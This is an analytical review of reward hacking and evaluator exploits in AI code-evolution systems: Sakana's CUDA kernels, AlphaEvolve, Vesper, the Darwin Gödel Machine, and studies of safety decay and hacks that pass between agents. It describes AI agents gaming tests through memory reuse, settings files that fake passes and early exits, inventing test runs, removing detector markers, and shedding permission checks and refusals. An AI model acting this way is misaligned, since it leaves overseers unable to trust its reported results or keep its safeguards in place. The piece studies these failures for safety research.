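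A huge speed-up can be real. One of the operations in question was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, which only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. If the baseline fully multiplies two 4,096×4,096 matrices, it does 4,096 multiplications for each number in the result, where one would be enough. A kernel that only scales the rows is correct and much faster, but its speed-up mostly reflects an inefficient baseline.

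Other speed-ups were fake, and people outside the company found out within days by running the published kernels. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user on X found a threefold slowdown instead of a speed-up. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. Another user, known as main_horse, helped Sakana find that some kernels had exploited the evaluator's handling of memory to avoid the correctness check.

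*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists among the common exploits a trick almost identical to that of the imaginary sorting program, which returned answers the evaluator had left in memory. If the evaluator runs the PyTorch version first and then releases the memory that held its output, the new kernel can request memory for its own output, receive the same region and write nothing to it. The evaluator then finds PyTorch's correct answer there and passes the kernel. The measured time is very short because the kernel did no work.

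Sakana amended its paper to say that the exploit had worked "in a small percentage of cases" and that it had strengthened the evaluator. Its later statement changed this to "in a number of cases". *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a Hackster article, reported that statement in a 24 February update and added that outside analysis had failed to verify the company's speed-ups. The amended paper also says that the researchers tested their top kernels on a range of inputs and checked for exploitative code, but it credits main_horse with helping to find the exploit.

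Seven months later, the company published a revised study with a new run. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, evolved kernels for 200 of the KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. Some kernels that exploited these flaws had apparent speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. In response, they built a stricter benchmark, robust-kbench. Sakana AI now shows the revised paper's abstract at the web address of the original announcement.

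Several of these flaws were in the tasks, not in the code that ran them. Some tasks had outputs so small that rounding errors could dominate them. If the evaluator accepts an error of up to 0.00001 and every correct output is smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass. Other tasks gave nearly the same output for different random inputs, so a kernel could ignore much of its input and still pass. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had already identified about 40 problematic tasks.

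The effect of fake results also depends on which statistic is reported. If 200 tasks have an average speed-up of 1.49 times, replacing four ordinary results with fake speed-ups of 100 times raises the average to about 3.5. The same four results would barely change the median, but just one of them would be enough to inflate the largest reported speed-up.

The later run still produced an average gain on the tasks that remained, so the statement in Kowatek's article that the system didn't work is too strong as a judgement on the method. But that run used newer language models and a different set of tasks, so it cannot confirm the February figures.

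### AlphaEvolve and leaky verifiers

AlphaEvolve also exploited flaws in its evaluators, even though expert mathematicians were working on the problems. Georgiev and colleagues call this a "cheating phenomenon". Their main example is a verifier that has to check a condition everywhere but can only check it at selected points.

One of the problems they studied shows why a search would be drawn to such a gap. The aim is to find the largest constant C for which every non-negative function f satisfies

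max over t of ∫ f(t − x) f(x) dx ≥ C · (∫ f(x) dx)²,

where t runs from −1/2 to 1/2 and the integral on the right from −1/4 to 1/4. Any valid function gives an upper limit on C, namely the left-hand side divided by the squared integral. AlphaEvolve therefore looks for functions that make this ratio as small as possible. If f could also take negative values, some of the products on the left would be negative and cancel positive ones, which can lower the ratio. A program that gets a few negative values past the verifier has an advantage over honest programs.

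Suppose the verifier checks whether f is negative only at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = 0.01 − sin²(10πx)

equals 0.01 at every one of those points, so it passes. Halfway between them it falls to −0.99, and it is negative almost everywhere. A finer grid would catch this function but not one that oscillates faster. A search that makes thousands of small changes to a function and keeps whatever lowers the ratio will tend to build up negative values wherever the verifier does not look.

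Georgiev and colleagues also mention exploits that relied on unreliable answers from cheap language models. They do not give the number of affected runs, so it is unclear from their account how often the problem arose. They conclude that evaluators need careful design.

### Vesper and the circles that did not fit

Ishibashi and colleagues reported how often evolved programs exploited the evaluator in Vesper, their system for evolving algorithms with coding agents. The task was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. The best human result was 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358.

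Each condition had two runs with a budget of 40 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. In half of the conditions, a second agent read each candidate's code and rejected those it judged to be exploits. Some agents could also search a database of earlier attempts. The candidate counts and flagged shares are averages over the two runs.

| Model | Exploit detection | Database | Candidates | Flagged | Highest raw score | Best score after exclusions |
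|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | on | yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | on | no | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | off | yes | 742 | – | over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | off | no | 452 | – | over 10¹⁰ | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | on | yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | on | no | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
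| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | off | yes | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | off | no | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

A score above 10¹⁰ means that the circles' radii add up to more than ten billion, inside a square one unit wide. The true limit is easy to work out. Circles that do not overlap cannot cover more than the area of the square, so π(r₁² + … + r₂₆²) ≤ 1. For any 26 numbers, the square of their sum is at most 26 times the sum of their squares. Together these give

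r₁ + … + r₂₆ ≤ √(26/π) ≈ 2.88.

Any score above 2.88 is therefore false. For the runs without detection, the researchers discarded every score above 3 before they reported the best one. This filter removes absurd results but would miss a program that gained 0.001 by letting its circles overlap slightly. The same best score, 2.63599, also appears in a condition with detection on, which is somewhat reassuring.

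Ishibashi and colleagues write that detection improved the larger model's results, but the best scores in their table do not show this. Without the database, the best score was 2.63599 whether detection was on or off. With the database, the best score was lower when detection was on. They also report 29 exploits among 352 candidates (8.2%) in the text, but an average of 26 among 338 in the table. The figures in the text may come from one of the two runs.

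The detector flagged none of the smaller model's candidates, so detection could affect that model's search only by using up tokens. Yet the model's best scores were lower with detection on, by 0.009 in one comparison and 0.024 in the other. It produced only slightly fewer candidates in those conditions, which suggests that much of the gap is chance. The larger model's gap of 0.005, from two runs, is therefore no evidence that detection harmed its search.

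### Do stronger models exploit more?

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce exploits at higher rates. The difference between their two models is probably real on this task. The detector flagged none of the roughly 376 candidates that the smaller model produced over four runs with detection on. At 7.8%, the lower of the larger model's exploit rates, about 29 of them would have been exploits.

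The detector was gpt-5.1-codex-mini, so it might have missed tricks in code written by the same model. But the smaller model also produced no impossible scores when detection was off, which supports the finding without relying on the detector. The rates for the larger model are less certain because they depend on a small model's judgment of what counts as an exploit.

The wider claim is much weaker because it rests on one geometry problem, two runs per condition and two models from the same company. The models differed both in capability and in how they worked, since the smaller one used about 400,000 tokens per candidate, several times as many as the larger one.

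Two results in the same table suggest that the model was not the only factor. With the same model, 16.6% of candidates were flagged when agents had access to the database, compared with 7.8% when they did not. The researchers also ran gpt-5.2-codex in OpenEvolve, where the model can write code but cannot explore files or run tests. It produced about 1,500 candidates per run there, and the highest score was 2.54. Unless the two systems' evaluators differed, the stronger model produced absurd scores only when it worked as an agent that could inspect its environment.

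Results from other systems are mixed. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for valid inputs on which an evolved program did worse than the human-written program it had replaced. It tested 30 evolved programs, made with three search systems and two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. It found 49 distinct weaknesses: 25 cases of slow running, 11 of high memory use, 7 of crashes or invalid results, and 6 of worse solutions.

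One of the crashes exposed such a weakness in a program that decides how many copies to run of each expert, a component of some large language models. The original program assigns copies one at a time, while the evolved version assigns up to 20 at once from a list of the busiest experts. On a workload with only 8 experts and 288 copies to assign, the evolved version read past the end of the list and crashed.

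Neither Claude nor GPT-5 was consistently worse. With a search system called Engram, their programs had similar weaknesses. With another, AdaEvolve, Claude's program for this task had three types of weakness and GPT-5's had none, but GPT-5's program was the worst of all on a database scheduling task. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the effect of the model depends on the search system around it. Both models in their study are strong, so it does not compare a strong model with a weak one, and a program can fail on new inputs without having exploited its evaluator. The developers of AdaEvolve and Engram told Zhou and colleagues that stronger search may exploit a score more aggressively when the score is the only objective.

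The length of the search may matter as much as the model. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues had agents improve code step by step against public tests, then measured the results on hidden ones. The share of optimisations that gained on the public tests but not on the hidden ones rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Over the whole study, the share was 73.8% on KernelBench and 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems. These figures are much higher than Vesper's partly because they include programs that merely overfit the public tests or scored well on them by luck.

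In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), by contrast, later agents in an evolved lineage exploited the evaluator less often than earlier ones. The agents' scaffolds had evolved to earn higher grades on research tasks, and the exploits were measured on kernel tasks that had played no part in selection. The paper does not identify which scaffold changes were responsible, but the agents improved while exploiting less, so greater ability does not automatically lead to more exploits.

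### How an exploit spreads

Vesper's published settings allow an estimate of how fast an undetected exploit would spread through the population. The population is split into five islands with up to five programs each. With probability 0.7, a new candidate's parent comes from the top 20% of an island, which here means the best program. Otherwise it comes from the other four. After every 50 candidates, each island copies its top 10% to its neighbours in a ring.

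The estimate needs some assumptions:

- The exploit outscores every honest program, and all of its offspring inherit it.
- A new program with the exploit takes the place of the lowest scorer on a full island.
- Each island produces one fifth of the new candidates.
- Each migration copies one program to both neighbouring islands, since 10% of five is less than one program.
- The exploit first appears just after a migration, which is the slowest case.

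If k of the five programs on an island have the exploit, the next parent has it with probability

0.7 + 0.3 × (k − 1)/4.

The first term is the chance of picking the best program. The second is the chance of picking one of the other k − 1 copies. The probability is 0.7 with one copy, then 0.775, 0.85 and 0.925. The expected number of candidates that the island needs to go from one copy to five is

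1/0.7 + 1/0.775 + 1/0.85 + 1/0.925 ≈ 5.

Five candidates on one island correspond to about 25 across the system, so the exploit usually fills its first island well before the next migration. That migration spreads it to two more islands, and the following one spreads it to the remaining two.

| Candidates since the exploit appeared | Islands with the exploit | Chance that the next parent has it |
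|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 14% |
| 50, before migration | 1 | 20% |
| 50, after migration | 3 | 48% |
| 100, before migration | 3 | 60% |
| 100, after migration | 5 | 88% |
| about 125 | 5 | 100% |

By then every possible parent has the exploit. In the 452-candidate condition, 125 candidates are a little over a quarter of the run. If migration went in only one direction around the ring, the exploit would take about 225 candidates to spread to every island. If only half of the offspring inherited the exploit, each island would take twice as long to fill, and the full spread would take about 150 candidates. The offspring without the exploit could not reverse the spread, because they would score lower and be replaced.

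Selection here depends only on rank, so a program with a false score of 2.64 spreads as fast as one with a false score of ten billion. The lower false score is more dangerous because nobody would notice the exploit from the score alone.

Vesper's results were not as bad as this estimate might suggest. Without detection, the larger model's runs still found packings that scored 2.63599. The exploits may have appeared late, after the search had already found its best honest program. Some offspring may also have lost the exploit and kept useful packing code from their parents. Ishibashi and colleagues do not report when the first exploit appeared in each run, so the estimate remains untested.

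The Darwin Gödel Machine's selection rule would slow the spread considerably, because scores cannot exceed 100% and an agent's chance of becoming a parent falls with each working child it has. Suppose the archive holds 24 honest agents, each with a score of 50% and one child, and one new agent with a false score of 99% and no children. Each honest agent has a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the new agent has a weight of 0.993. The new agent's chance of becoming the next parent is 0.993/6.993, or 14%, the same as the exploit's initial chance in Vesper.

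Once the new agent has a child, its weight halves. If the child inherits the exploit, it starts with a weight of 0.993, so the two together have a 20% chance of supplying the next parent. The lineage keeps growing, but much more slowly than in Vesper. If agents without the exploit continue to have children that score 50%, the exploit's share of parents after 125 candidates would be a little over a third by a rough estimate, compared with 100% in Vesper. The agents without the exploit also stay in the archive, so the search could resume from them if someone discovered the exploit and removed its lineage.

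The penalty for having children therefore limits any one agent but not a family of agents that share the same exploit. The penalty also doesn't make exploits less likely to arise. In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent raised its score by removing the markers that the evaluator relied on.

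## Faked test runs and removed markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The language model behind the agents sometimes wrote out a test run with passing results although no test had run. Zhang and colleagues then ran a separate search that scored agents on how well they avoided this. One agent got a perfect score by changing its logging to remove the markers used to detect fake test runs. The fake runs themselves earned no reward, so the two findings together do not show an AI faking test results to get a higher score.

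### Test runs that never happened

In tool-use hallucination, a model writes out a tool call and its result as text although no tool ran. In Appendix H of their paper, Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to do this when its prompt was very long and contained the inputs and outputs of all its earlier tool calls.

The paper's example comes from a task on Django, a Python framework for building websites. Claude chose a command for running the tests, but instead of sending it to the command tool, it made up the output. This included start-up messages, six named tests that each ended in "ok", and a total time of 0.001 seconds. Claude then described what each test had verified and explained the short time by saying that the tests only imitated the database program. It concluded that the problem was fixed and verified.

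The scaffold did not run the call because it was in the wrong format, so there was no real result to contradict the invented one. The invented text had labels for the tool's name, its input, its result and the response to that result, the same four items the scaffold logs for real calls. Claude may therefore have been continuing a pattern that already filled its prompt, as models trained to predict text tend to do. The paper does not test this explanation.

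### How a fake result misleads later steps

Sakana AI's post explains that the fake log becomes part of the agent's context, and the agent later treats its changes as having passed the tests. The model has no other record of what happened, and an invented test run can look just like a real one in its prompt.

A passing test is useful evidence because faulty code usually fails. Suppose half of an agent's draft patches are correct, and the tests pass 95% of the correct patches and 10% of the faulty ones. After a real pass, the chance that the patch is correct rises from 50% to

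0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 90%.

If the model invents a pass whether or not the patch works, the chance that the patch works stays at 50%. An agent that relies on the invented result will stop working on many patches that still need fixing. If it makes the same mistake while editing its own scaffold, it might produce a broken child that a real test would have caught, although the paper does not report a case of this.

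In the main experiments, inventing test results gave an agent no direct advantage in selection, because its score came from the benchmark's own tests, which the evaluator ran on the finished patch. Inventing results probably lowered the agent's score somewhat.

Selection could still have affected the behaviour indirectly by changing the length of the prompt. An evolved agent that makes several attempts and records them may have longer prompts than the starting agent. But Zhang and colleagues list better management of long contexts among the improvements the search found. They do not compare how often the starting agent and its descendants invented tool calls, so there is no evidence that the search made the problem better or worse.

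### Scoring agents on tool use

The follow-up experiment used the same settings as the main SWE-bench run, except for its length, the number of tasks and the score. It ran for 150 iterations and tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues considered three enough because an agent that hallucinates tool use on one task is likely to do so on others.

The scaffold wrote markers into its log whenever a tool actually ran. Because the log becomes part of the prompt, a model that imitates a tool call will often copy the markers too. The detector counted any marker in text written by Claude as a hallucination.

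Each task had a score from 0 to 2. The first point depended on whether the detector found a hallucination. The second was available only if it found none, and required Claude to use a tool every time the scaffold called it. Without the second point, an agent could have scored perfectly by never using tools at all. If each point is all or nothing, the rule is:

```
for each task:
    if a marker appears in Claude's own text:   score 0
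    else if every call to Claude used a tool:   score 2
    otherwise:                                  score 1
final score = average over the three tasks
```

Under this rule, task scores of 2, 2 and 1 average 1.67. Possible averages run from 0 to 2 in steps of one third, so 1.67 is one point on one task short of a perfect score.

Testing an agent on three tasks can reveal a serious problem, but three clean results are only weak evidence that there isn't one. An agent with a 63% chance of hallucinating tool use on each task, independent of the others, would still have a 5% chance of completing all three without a hallucination. If the tasks tend to go well or badly together, as the researchers assumed, three clean results are even weaker evidence.

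While editing themselves, the agents could not see the functions that checked for hallucinations. They could access the code that wrote the markers, because it was part of their own scaffold, but they had instructions not to change the markers.

### Nodes 96 and 114

Zhang and colleagues describe two promising agents from this run, node 96 and node 114, named for their places in the tree of variants.

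Node 96 scored 1.67, and the researchers found no sign that it had hacked its objective. The agents in its lineage first improved their logs of tool calls to recognise hallucinations more reliably. They then tried several remedies, such as deleting an invented tool call from the output when no tool had run.

Claude may still invent a test run, but deleting the text keeps later steps from reading it. The deletion also removes any copied markers, so this kind of repair could raise the score even if it cleaned only the log the detector read and left the invented result in Claude's prompt. The researchers say only that node 96 addressed the problem "to some extent". They do not report how it performed on other tasks or whether it was still as good at writing code.

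If the points were all or nothing, a score of 1.67 means the detector found no hallucination on any of the three tasks. Node 96 would have lost one point because Claude did not use a tool in every call on one task. That may not be a fault, since a model can finish a task by explaining its answer, which doesn't require a tool.

Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to the starting agent. The second modification changed the function that handles the conversation with Claude. Previously, the function logged each tool call's name, input and result in separate entries, each under its own marker, and labelled Claude's response with a fourth marker. The new code combined the name, input and result into one entry and replaced all four markers with ordinary labels. The tools worked as before, and the log still recorded what they did.

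Without markers in its prompt, Claude had none to copy. It could invent a test run in the new log format, and the detector would find nothing:

| What Claude does | Log with markers | Log without markers |
|---|---|---|
| Makes only real tool calls | no hallucination found | no hallucination found |
| Invents a call and copies the log's format | hallucination found | no hallucination found |
| Invents a call in a different format | no hallucination found | no hallucination found |

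The detector had the weakness in the last row from the start, because it could recognise an invented call only if Claude copied a marker.

The table accounts for the first point on each task but not the second, which depended on real tool use. If the evaluator had counted tool calls by their markers, node 114 should have lost that point. The evaluator may have counted them another way, or treated a log without markers as having no problems. The appendix does not explain this, and the README in Zhang and colleagues' published code does not identify the file that calculates the score.

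### Evasion or reformatting?

Zhang and colleagues call node 114 a case of objective hacking because it scored highly without solving the problem. That description is accurate whatever led to the change, but it is much less clear whether the model removed the markers to defeat the detector.

The best evidence for deliberate evasion is that the agent changed the markers despite instructions not to. A capable model could also have guessed, without seeing the detector, that one existed and that the markers were for it. Its task was to reduce invented tool calls, its code put special markers on real ones, and it had been told to leave those markers alone.

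However, the edit also looks like ordinary tidying. Programmers often replace loose text labels with structured records, and a comment in the new code describes the change that way. An agent that wanted only to hide its tool use could have deleted the log entries, but this one kept the tool's name, input and result. A clearer log could also be a reasonable first step towards recognising invented calls, and the agents in node 96's lineage began by improving their logs. On this reading, the model overlooked or ignored an instruction, and the result was rewarded by a score that could not detect the damage.

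The tidying explanation fits the published evidence somewhat better, mainly because the agent could not see the checking functions and preserved the information in the log. Evasion is still possible, since a model that meant to evade the detector could have written the same comment, and keeping the information would have made the edit look harmless.

It is also unclear which model had the idea. In the main experiments, OpenAI's o1 suggested each improvement, and Claude carried it out. The appendix includes the code change behind node 114 but not the suggestion that led to it. If o1 proposed a new log format, Claude may only have followed one instruction at the expense of another. Zhang and colleagues have published the models' output logs from the experiments, and these may show how the change came about.

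Researchers could test the motive more directly by giving node 114's parent the same editing task many times and showing it the detector's code in half of the attempts. If it removed the markers much more often after reading the code, that would suggest the model was using its knowledge of the detector to get a better score, whereas equal rates would point to careless editing. The model's written reasoning might provide further evidence, although a model's stated reasons are not always its real ones.

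Node 114 would have scored 2.0 regardless of motive. Sakana AI says the researchers caught the false result quickly because the archive recorded every code change.

### The paper and the blog post

Sakana AI's post describes both findings in stronger terms than the paper does. The post presents the fake test runs as a case where the Darwin Gödel Machine "hacked its reward function". In the paper, Zhang and colleagues attribute them to Claude's behaviour with long prompts and use "objective hacking" only for the later experiment.

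The paper's description is more accurate, because a fake test run could not raise a benchmark score. In the follow-up experiment, an invented call lowered the score if the detector caught it. Claude was wrong about what it had done, and this mistake made the agent less reliable, but it was not reward hacking.

The post also describes the behavior in terms of intent, saying that the system would "pretend" to use tools, that it was "sabotaging" the detector by removing the markers, and that more work is needed to stop the model from attempting to "cheat". A caption adds that the model seems to know it should run the tests but creates a fake log instead. The example shows that Claude could name a test command, but not that it knew the command had not run. The explanation of the 0.001-second running time could be a cover story or part of the same confusion.

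The two accounts also differ on how often each outcome occurred. Sakana AI says in its post that the system provided real solutions "in many instances" and removed the markers "in some cases". The appendix describes one partial solution and one case of marker removal in detail, and gives no totals. Sakana AI may be counting related agents from the same run, or drawing on other runs that the paper does not describe.

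The general safety statements are also hard to compare with these results. Zhang and colleagues found "no evidence of harmful or malicious behavior" in the agents, which is consistent with node 114 if the model was merely careless. They say the agents' changes focused "primarily" on improving coding ability. Sakana AI says in its post that the changes focused "solely" on coding ability, but later describes an agent that disabled a detector.

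### Did hiding the checks help?

Zhang and colleagues say that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the checking functions. This is plausible, because an agent that can read the detector's code can avoid producing the text that triggers it without fixing the underlying problem. Hiding the functions did not prevent objective hacking at node 114, because the agent could still edit the code that contained the markers.

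The paper gives no figures for this comparison, such as how many runs the researchers made with the functions visible or how many agents hacked the objective. It also does not describe what those agents did. Zhang and colleagues presented the paper as a poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and the revised version repeats the claim without adding numbers.

A fair comparison of objective hacking would count separate runs, or at least separate edits that introduced an exploit, rather than individual agents. Agents in the same run are related, so if one removes the markers and has thirty descendants, all thirty-one may have false scores because of a single edit.

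It would also take a fair number of runs. Suppose researchers ran the search 20 times with the functions visible and 20 times with them hidden, and found hacking in five of the first group and one of the second. Chance alone could produce this fivefold difference. If hiding the functions had no effect, six affected runs would still split at least this unevenly about 18% of the time.

Repeating this experiment a few times would have been affordable. At the main experiment's price of about $350 for 60 tasks, testing 150 agents on three tasks each would cost about $2,600, plus the cost of the self-modifications. Evaluating eight such runs would have cost about as much as the whole main SWE-bench run. The published results describe one run in detail, and a second might have produced several agents like node 114, or none.

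The paper also doesn't report how often Claude invented tool calls at different prompt lengths, or how often the invented results led an agent to submit a faulty patch. Without those figures, readers cannot tell how much node 96 improved on the starting agent in normal use.

The researchers did not repeat the experiment with a newer model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Related errors were still a research problem in 2026. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (2026) describes tool-calling hallucinations as a critical vulnerability of language models and presents a method for detecting them from a model's internal activity while it generates a reply. The method was up to 86.4% accurate and was particularly good at spotting wrong parameters and unsuitable tools. An invented test run is a different kind of error, so the figure may not apply to it. Even if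 it did, the alarms would be hard to use when errors are rare, because most would be false. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 tool calls were hallucinated, and the detector were right 86.4% of the time about both real and hallucinated calls, it would catch about nine of the ten but also raise about 135 false alarms.

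## Safety properties that no score measures

Removing the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine changed the score that the search was optimising. Other edits weaken safeguards that the score does not measure. If an edit improves an agent's benchmark score but also deletes a permission check, the outer loop keeps the agent because of its score, and its descendants lack the check too.

Safeguards inside the scaffold are especially vulnerable because these agents edit the scaffold. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) lists the removal of safety restrictions as a possible risk of its method but does not report that it happened.

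### Drift and decline

Suppose a coding agent's scaffold has 100 checks that ask for permission before a risky action, such as deleting a file. In each round, the search makes two edited copies of the current agent and keeps the one with the higher score. Each edit also adds or removes one permission check, with equal probability.

If the checks have no effect on the score, their number follows a random walk. Its average stays at 100, but its standard deviation after n rounds is √n, so the number of checks differs more between runs over time.

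Now suppose that asking permission takes time, and slower agents solve slightly fewer tasks. When one child has gained a check and the other has lost one, the child with fewer checks wins 60% of the time instead of 50%. The children differ in this way in half of all rounds, so the expected change per round is ½ × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.1 checks.

| Rounds | Checks do not affect the score | Checks slightly lower the score |
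|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 ± 5 | 97.5 ± 5 |
| 100 | 100 ± 10 | 90 ± 10 |
| 400 | 100 ± 20 | 60 ± 20 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. The decline from a trade-off grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while drift grows only with the square root of that number, so even a slight trade-off outweighs drift in a long search. In a short search, the two are hard to tell apart. After 100 rounds, nearly one in five runs without the trade-off will have lost ten or more checks, and about one in seven runs with it will have more checks than they started with. A single before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence of the cause.

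Real edits are probably less balanced than this, since it is easier to break a safeguard than to build one. The search discards an edit that breaks the agent's main task because the score falls, but breaking an untested safeguard does not lower the score, so the search does not filter out those edits. If each edit has a 1% chance of breaking the safeguard and no edit repairs it, the chance that it still works after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, even if the safeguard does not lower the agent's score.

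### A shortcut that became unsafe

A safeguard can also fail under conditions that the tests leave out. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models edit programs to make them cheaper to run. One edit stored the result of a permission check and reused it until the access token's version number changed. This was correct under the original rules and passed every test. The researchers then introduced delegated permission, which someone else can revoke without changing that number. After a revocation, the edited program kept acting without permission, while the original program stayed correct because it checked every time.

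The outcome depended heavily on which model edited the programs. Of the 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe afterward. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to leave permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

A second experiment used the archive and selection code of OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In 22 of 48 runs, the search kept choosing an unsafe program because of a high score from before the rule change, although the archive also held a correct program. When the researchers rescored the archived programs with updated tests and let the search continue, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed. Three of those final programs still behaved unsafely under new combinations of events.

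Programs in these tasks could be both safe and cheaper to run. In another part of the study, Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied the full set of tests from the start. The final programs were all correct and cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests.

### What happens when a search ignores safety

In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) ran the same evolutionary search with different objectives. The search evolved scaffolds that coordinate several language-model agents. It started from seven hand-designed scaffolds, and in each generation Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ten new ones by changing one parent or combining two. The search grouped similar scaffolds and drew parents from every group.

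In capability-only mode, the parent was the highest scorer in its group. In "blue" mode, the search also measured safety by sending each scaffold harmful requests and having a language model judge the replies. It chose parents from each group's Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other scaffold beats on one measure without scoring lower on the other. "Red" mode rewarded capability and unsafe replies.

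After 20 generations in capability-only mode, safety had risen modestly. Rosser and Foerster conclude that ignoring safety does not strongly push it in either direction, which resembles the neutral column of the table above. The capability tests were questions on reading, general knowledge and science, so refusing a harmful request did not lower a scaffold's score.

The result doesn't rule out a slow decline, because the runs were short and the safety measurements were unstable. One hand-designed scaffold gave safe replies to 18.0% of requests in one experiment and the equivalent of 53.6% in another, a gap far larger than the stated margins of about six points.

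Results for secure coding are similar. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, measured whether agents' code worked and whether it withstood known attacks. When the search selected only for working code, security rose by 3.3 percentage points on the tasks used in the search and fell by 3.4 on unseen tasks. On a second benchmark, it rose by 3.6 points on the search tasks and fell by 7.1 on unseen ones. Each set had only 28 or 30 tasks, so these changes amount to one or two tasks, too few to support the paper's conclusion that agents evolved for one objective quietly get worse at the other. The researchers also note that better scaffolds often improved both.

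*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger losses of safety in agents that change themselves. Going by the paper's descriptions, only one of the tested systems selects among competing variants.

| System | How it changes | Selects among variants? | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFlow | searches for better workflows and keeps the best scorer | yes | refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |
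| SE-Agent, for coding | stores strategies from past attempts | no | refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Absolute-Zero and AgentGen | train on tasks they generate | no | safety fell in every model tested |
| SEAgent, for computer use | trains on tasks built around its failures | no | safety fell in most risk categories |
| Agents that write and reuse tools | add to their own toolset | no | 65.5% of cases unsafe, with no earlier measurement |

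AFlow's starting workflow requested one answer from a model. After 20 iterations on ordinary coding problems, the best workflow requested three and added a step to choose among them. This helps with coding but also makes refusals rarer. In one example, the model wrote both a harmless imitation of a malicious program and a version that really contacted an attacker's server, and the selection step picked the real one because it was more complete.

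Asking three times could by itself explain most of the drop in refusals. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, and the last step always selected an answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8%, of requests. The measured rate was 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the match is only suggestive, but it illustrates how one useful edit could remove most refusals. Shao and colleagues tested only one evolved workflow, so their result does not establish how often this happens.

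The other systems lost safety without any selection between variants. Absolute-Zero's safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. A customer-service agent with a memory was stable for about 50 rounds, then changed abruptly after it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. These cases are good reasons to worry about agents that change themselves, but they are not evidence that selection causes the decline.

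### Hacks that pass between agents

An exploit can also spread without parent selection, when one agent reads another's work. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using programming problems and an evaluator that submissions could manipulate. For example, a program could end the test process with a success signal before any test failed, or include a settings file that reported failures as passes. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed this evaluator and failed a stricter one.

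Hu and colleagues trained small models until the models relied on these tricks, then showed the passing submissions to other agents as a library of solutions that had satisfied the grader. After ten examples of the settings-file trick, 84.9% of Claude Opus 4.7's submissions were hacks, compared with 76.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 17.4% of Claude Opus 5's and 0.4% of GPT-5.5's. The early-exit trick spread much less. They suggest this is because a settings file looks like ordinary test code, whereas an exit command has no obvious purpose in a solution.

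The tricks also passed through written plans. One of the trained models acted as planner for agents that had never been trained to hack, and the planner and agents could both revise their work after feedback. Llama 3.3 70B then submitted a hack on 40.9% of problems and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 13.5%, compared with none for either under an ordinary planner. Some agents, most often Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7, also picked up tricks from a shared memory of earlier submissions and their results.

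In longer chains, each agent learned from the passing submissions of the one before it, and only the first agent saw work from the original hacker. Whether a rare hack grows or dies out in such a chain depends on

R = kθ₁/u₀,

where k is the number of examples each agent sees, θ₁ is the chance that it copies the hack when one example contains it, and u₀ is its success rate when none does. If a small share x of the examples are hacks, an agent has a chance of about kx of seeing one, so it produces new hacks at a rate of about kxθ₁, against passing solutions at a rate of u₀. The next share is therefore about R times x.

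With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, R is 0.63 for an agent that solves 80% of its tasks, so the hack dies out, and 1.67 for an agent that solves 30%, so the hack spreads. In the experiments, genuine solutions generally diluted the hacks on the full set of tasks, but on hard tasks hacking persisted in several chains and grew in some.

As Gemini 3.1 Pro's early-exit hacks passed along these chains, more of them came with comments justifying the hack, and the comments became more persuasive. No score measured persuasiveness, but agents are probably more likely to copy a hack that has a convincing justification, which would let the justification spread too.

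The study did not use evolutionary search, but its agents learned only from submissions that passed the evaluator. AlphaEvolve and similar systems also put successful earlier programs in the prompt, so hacks could spread the same way in them. However, the study's original hacks came from models trained to produce them, and nobody has measured how readily hacks spread between lineages in an evolutionary run.

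### The wider arguments about selection

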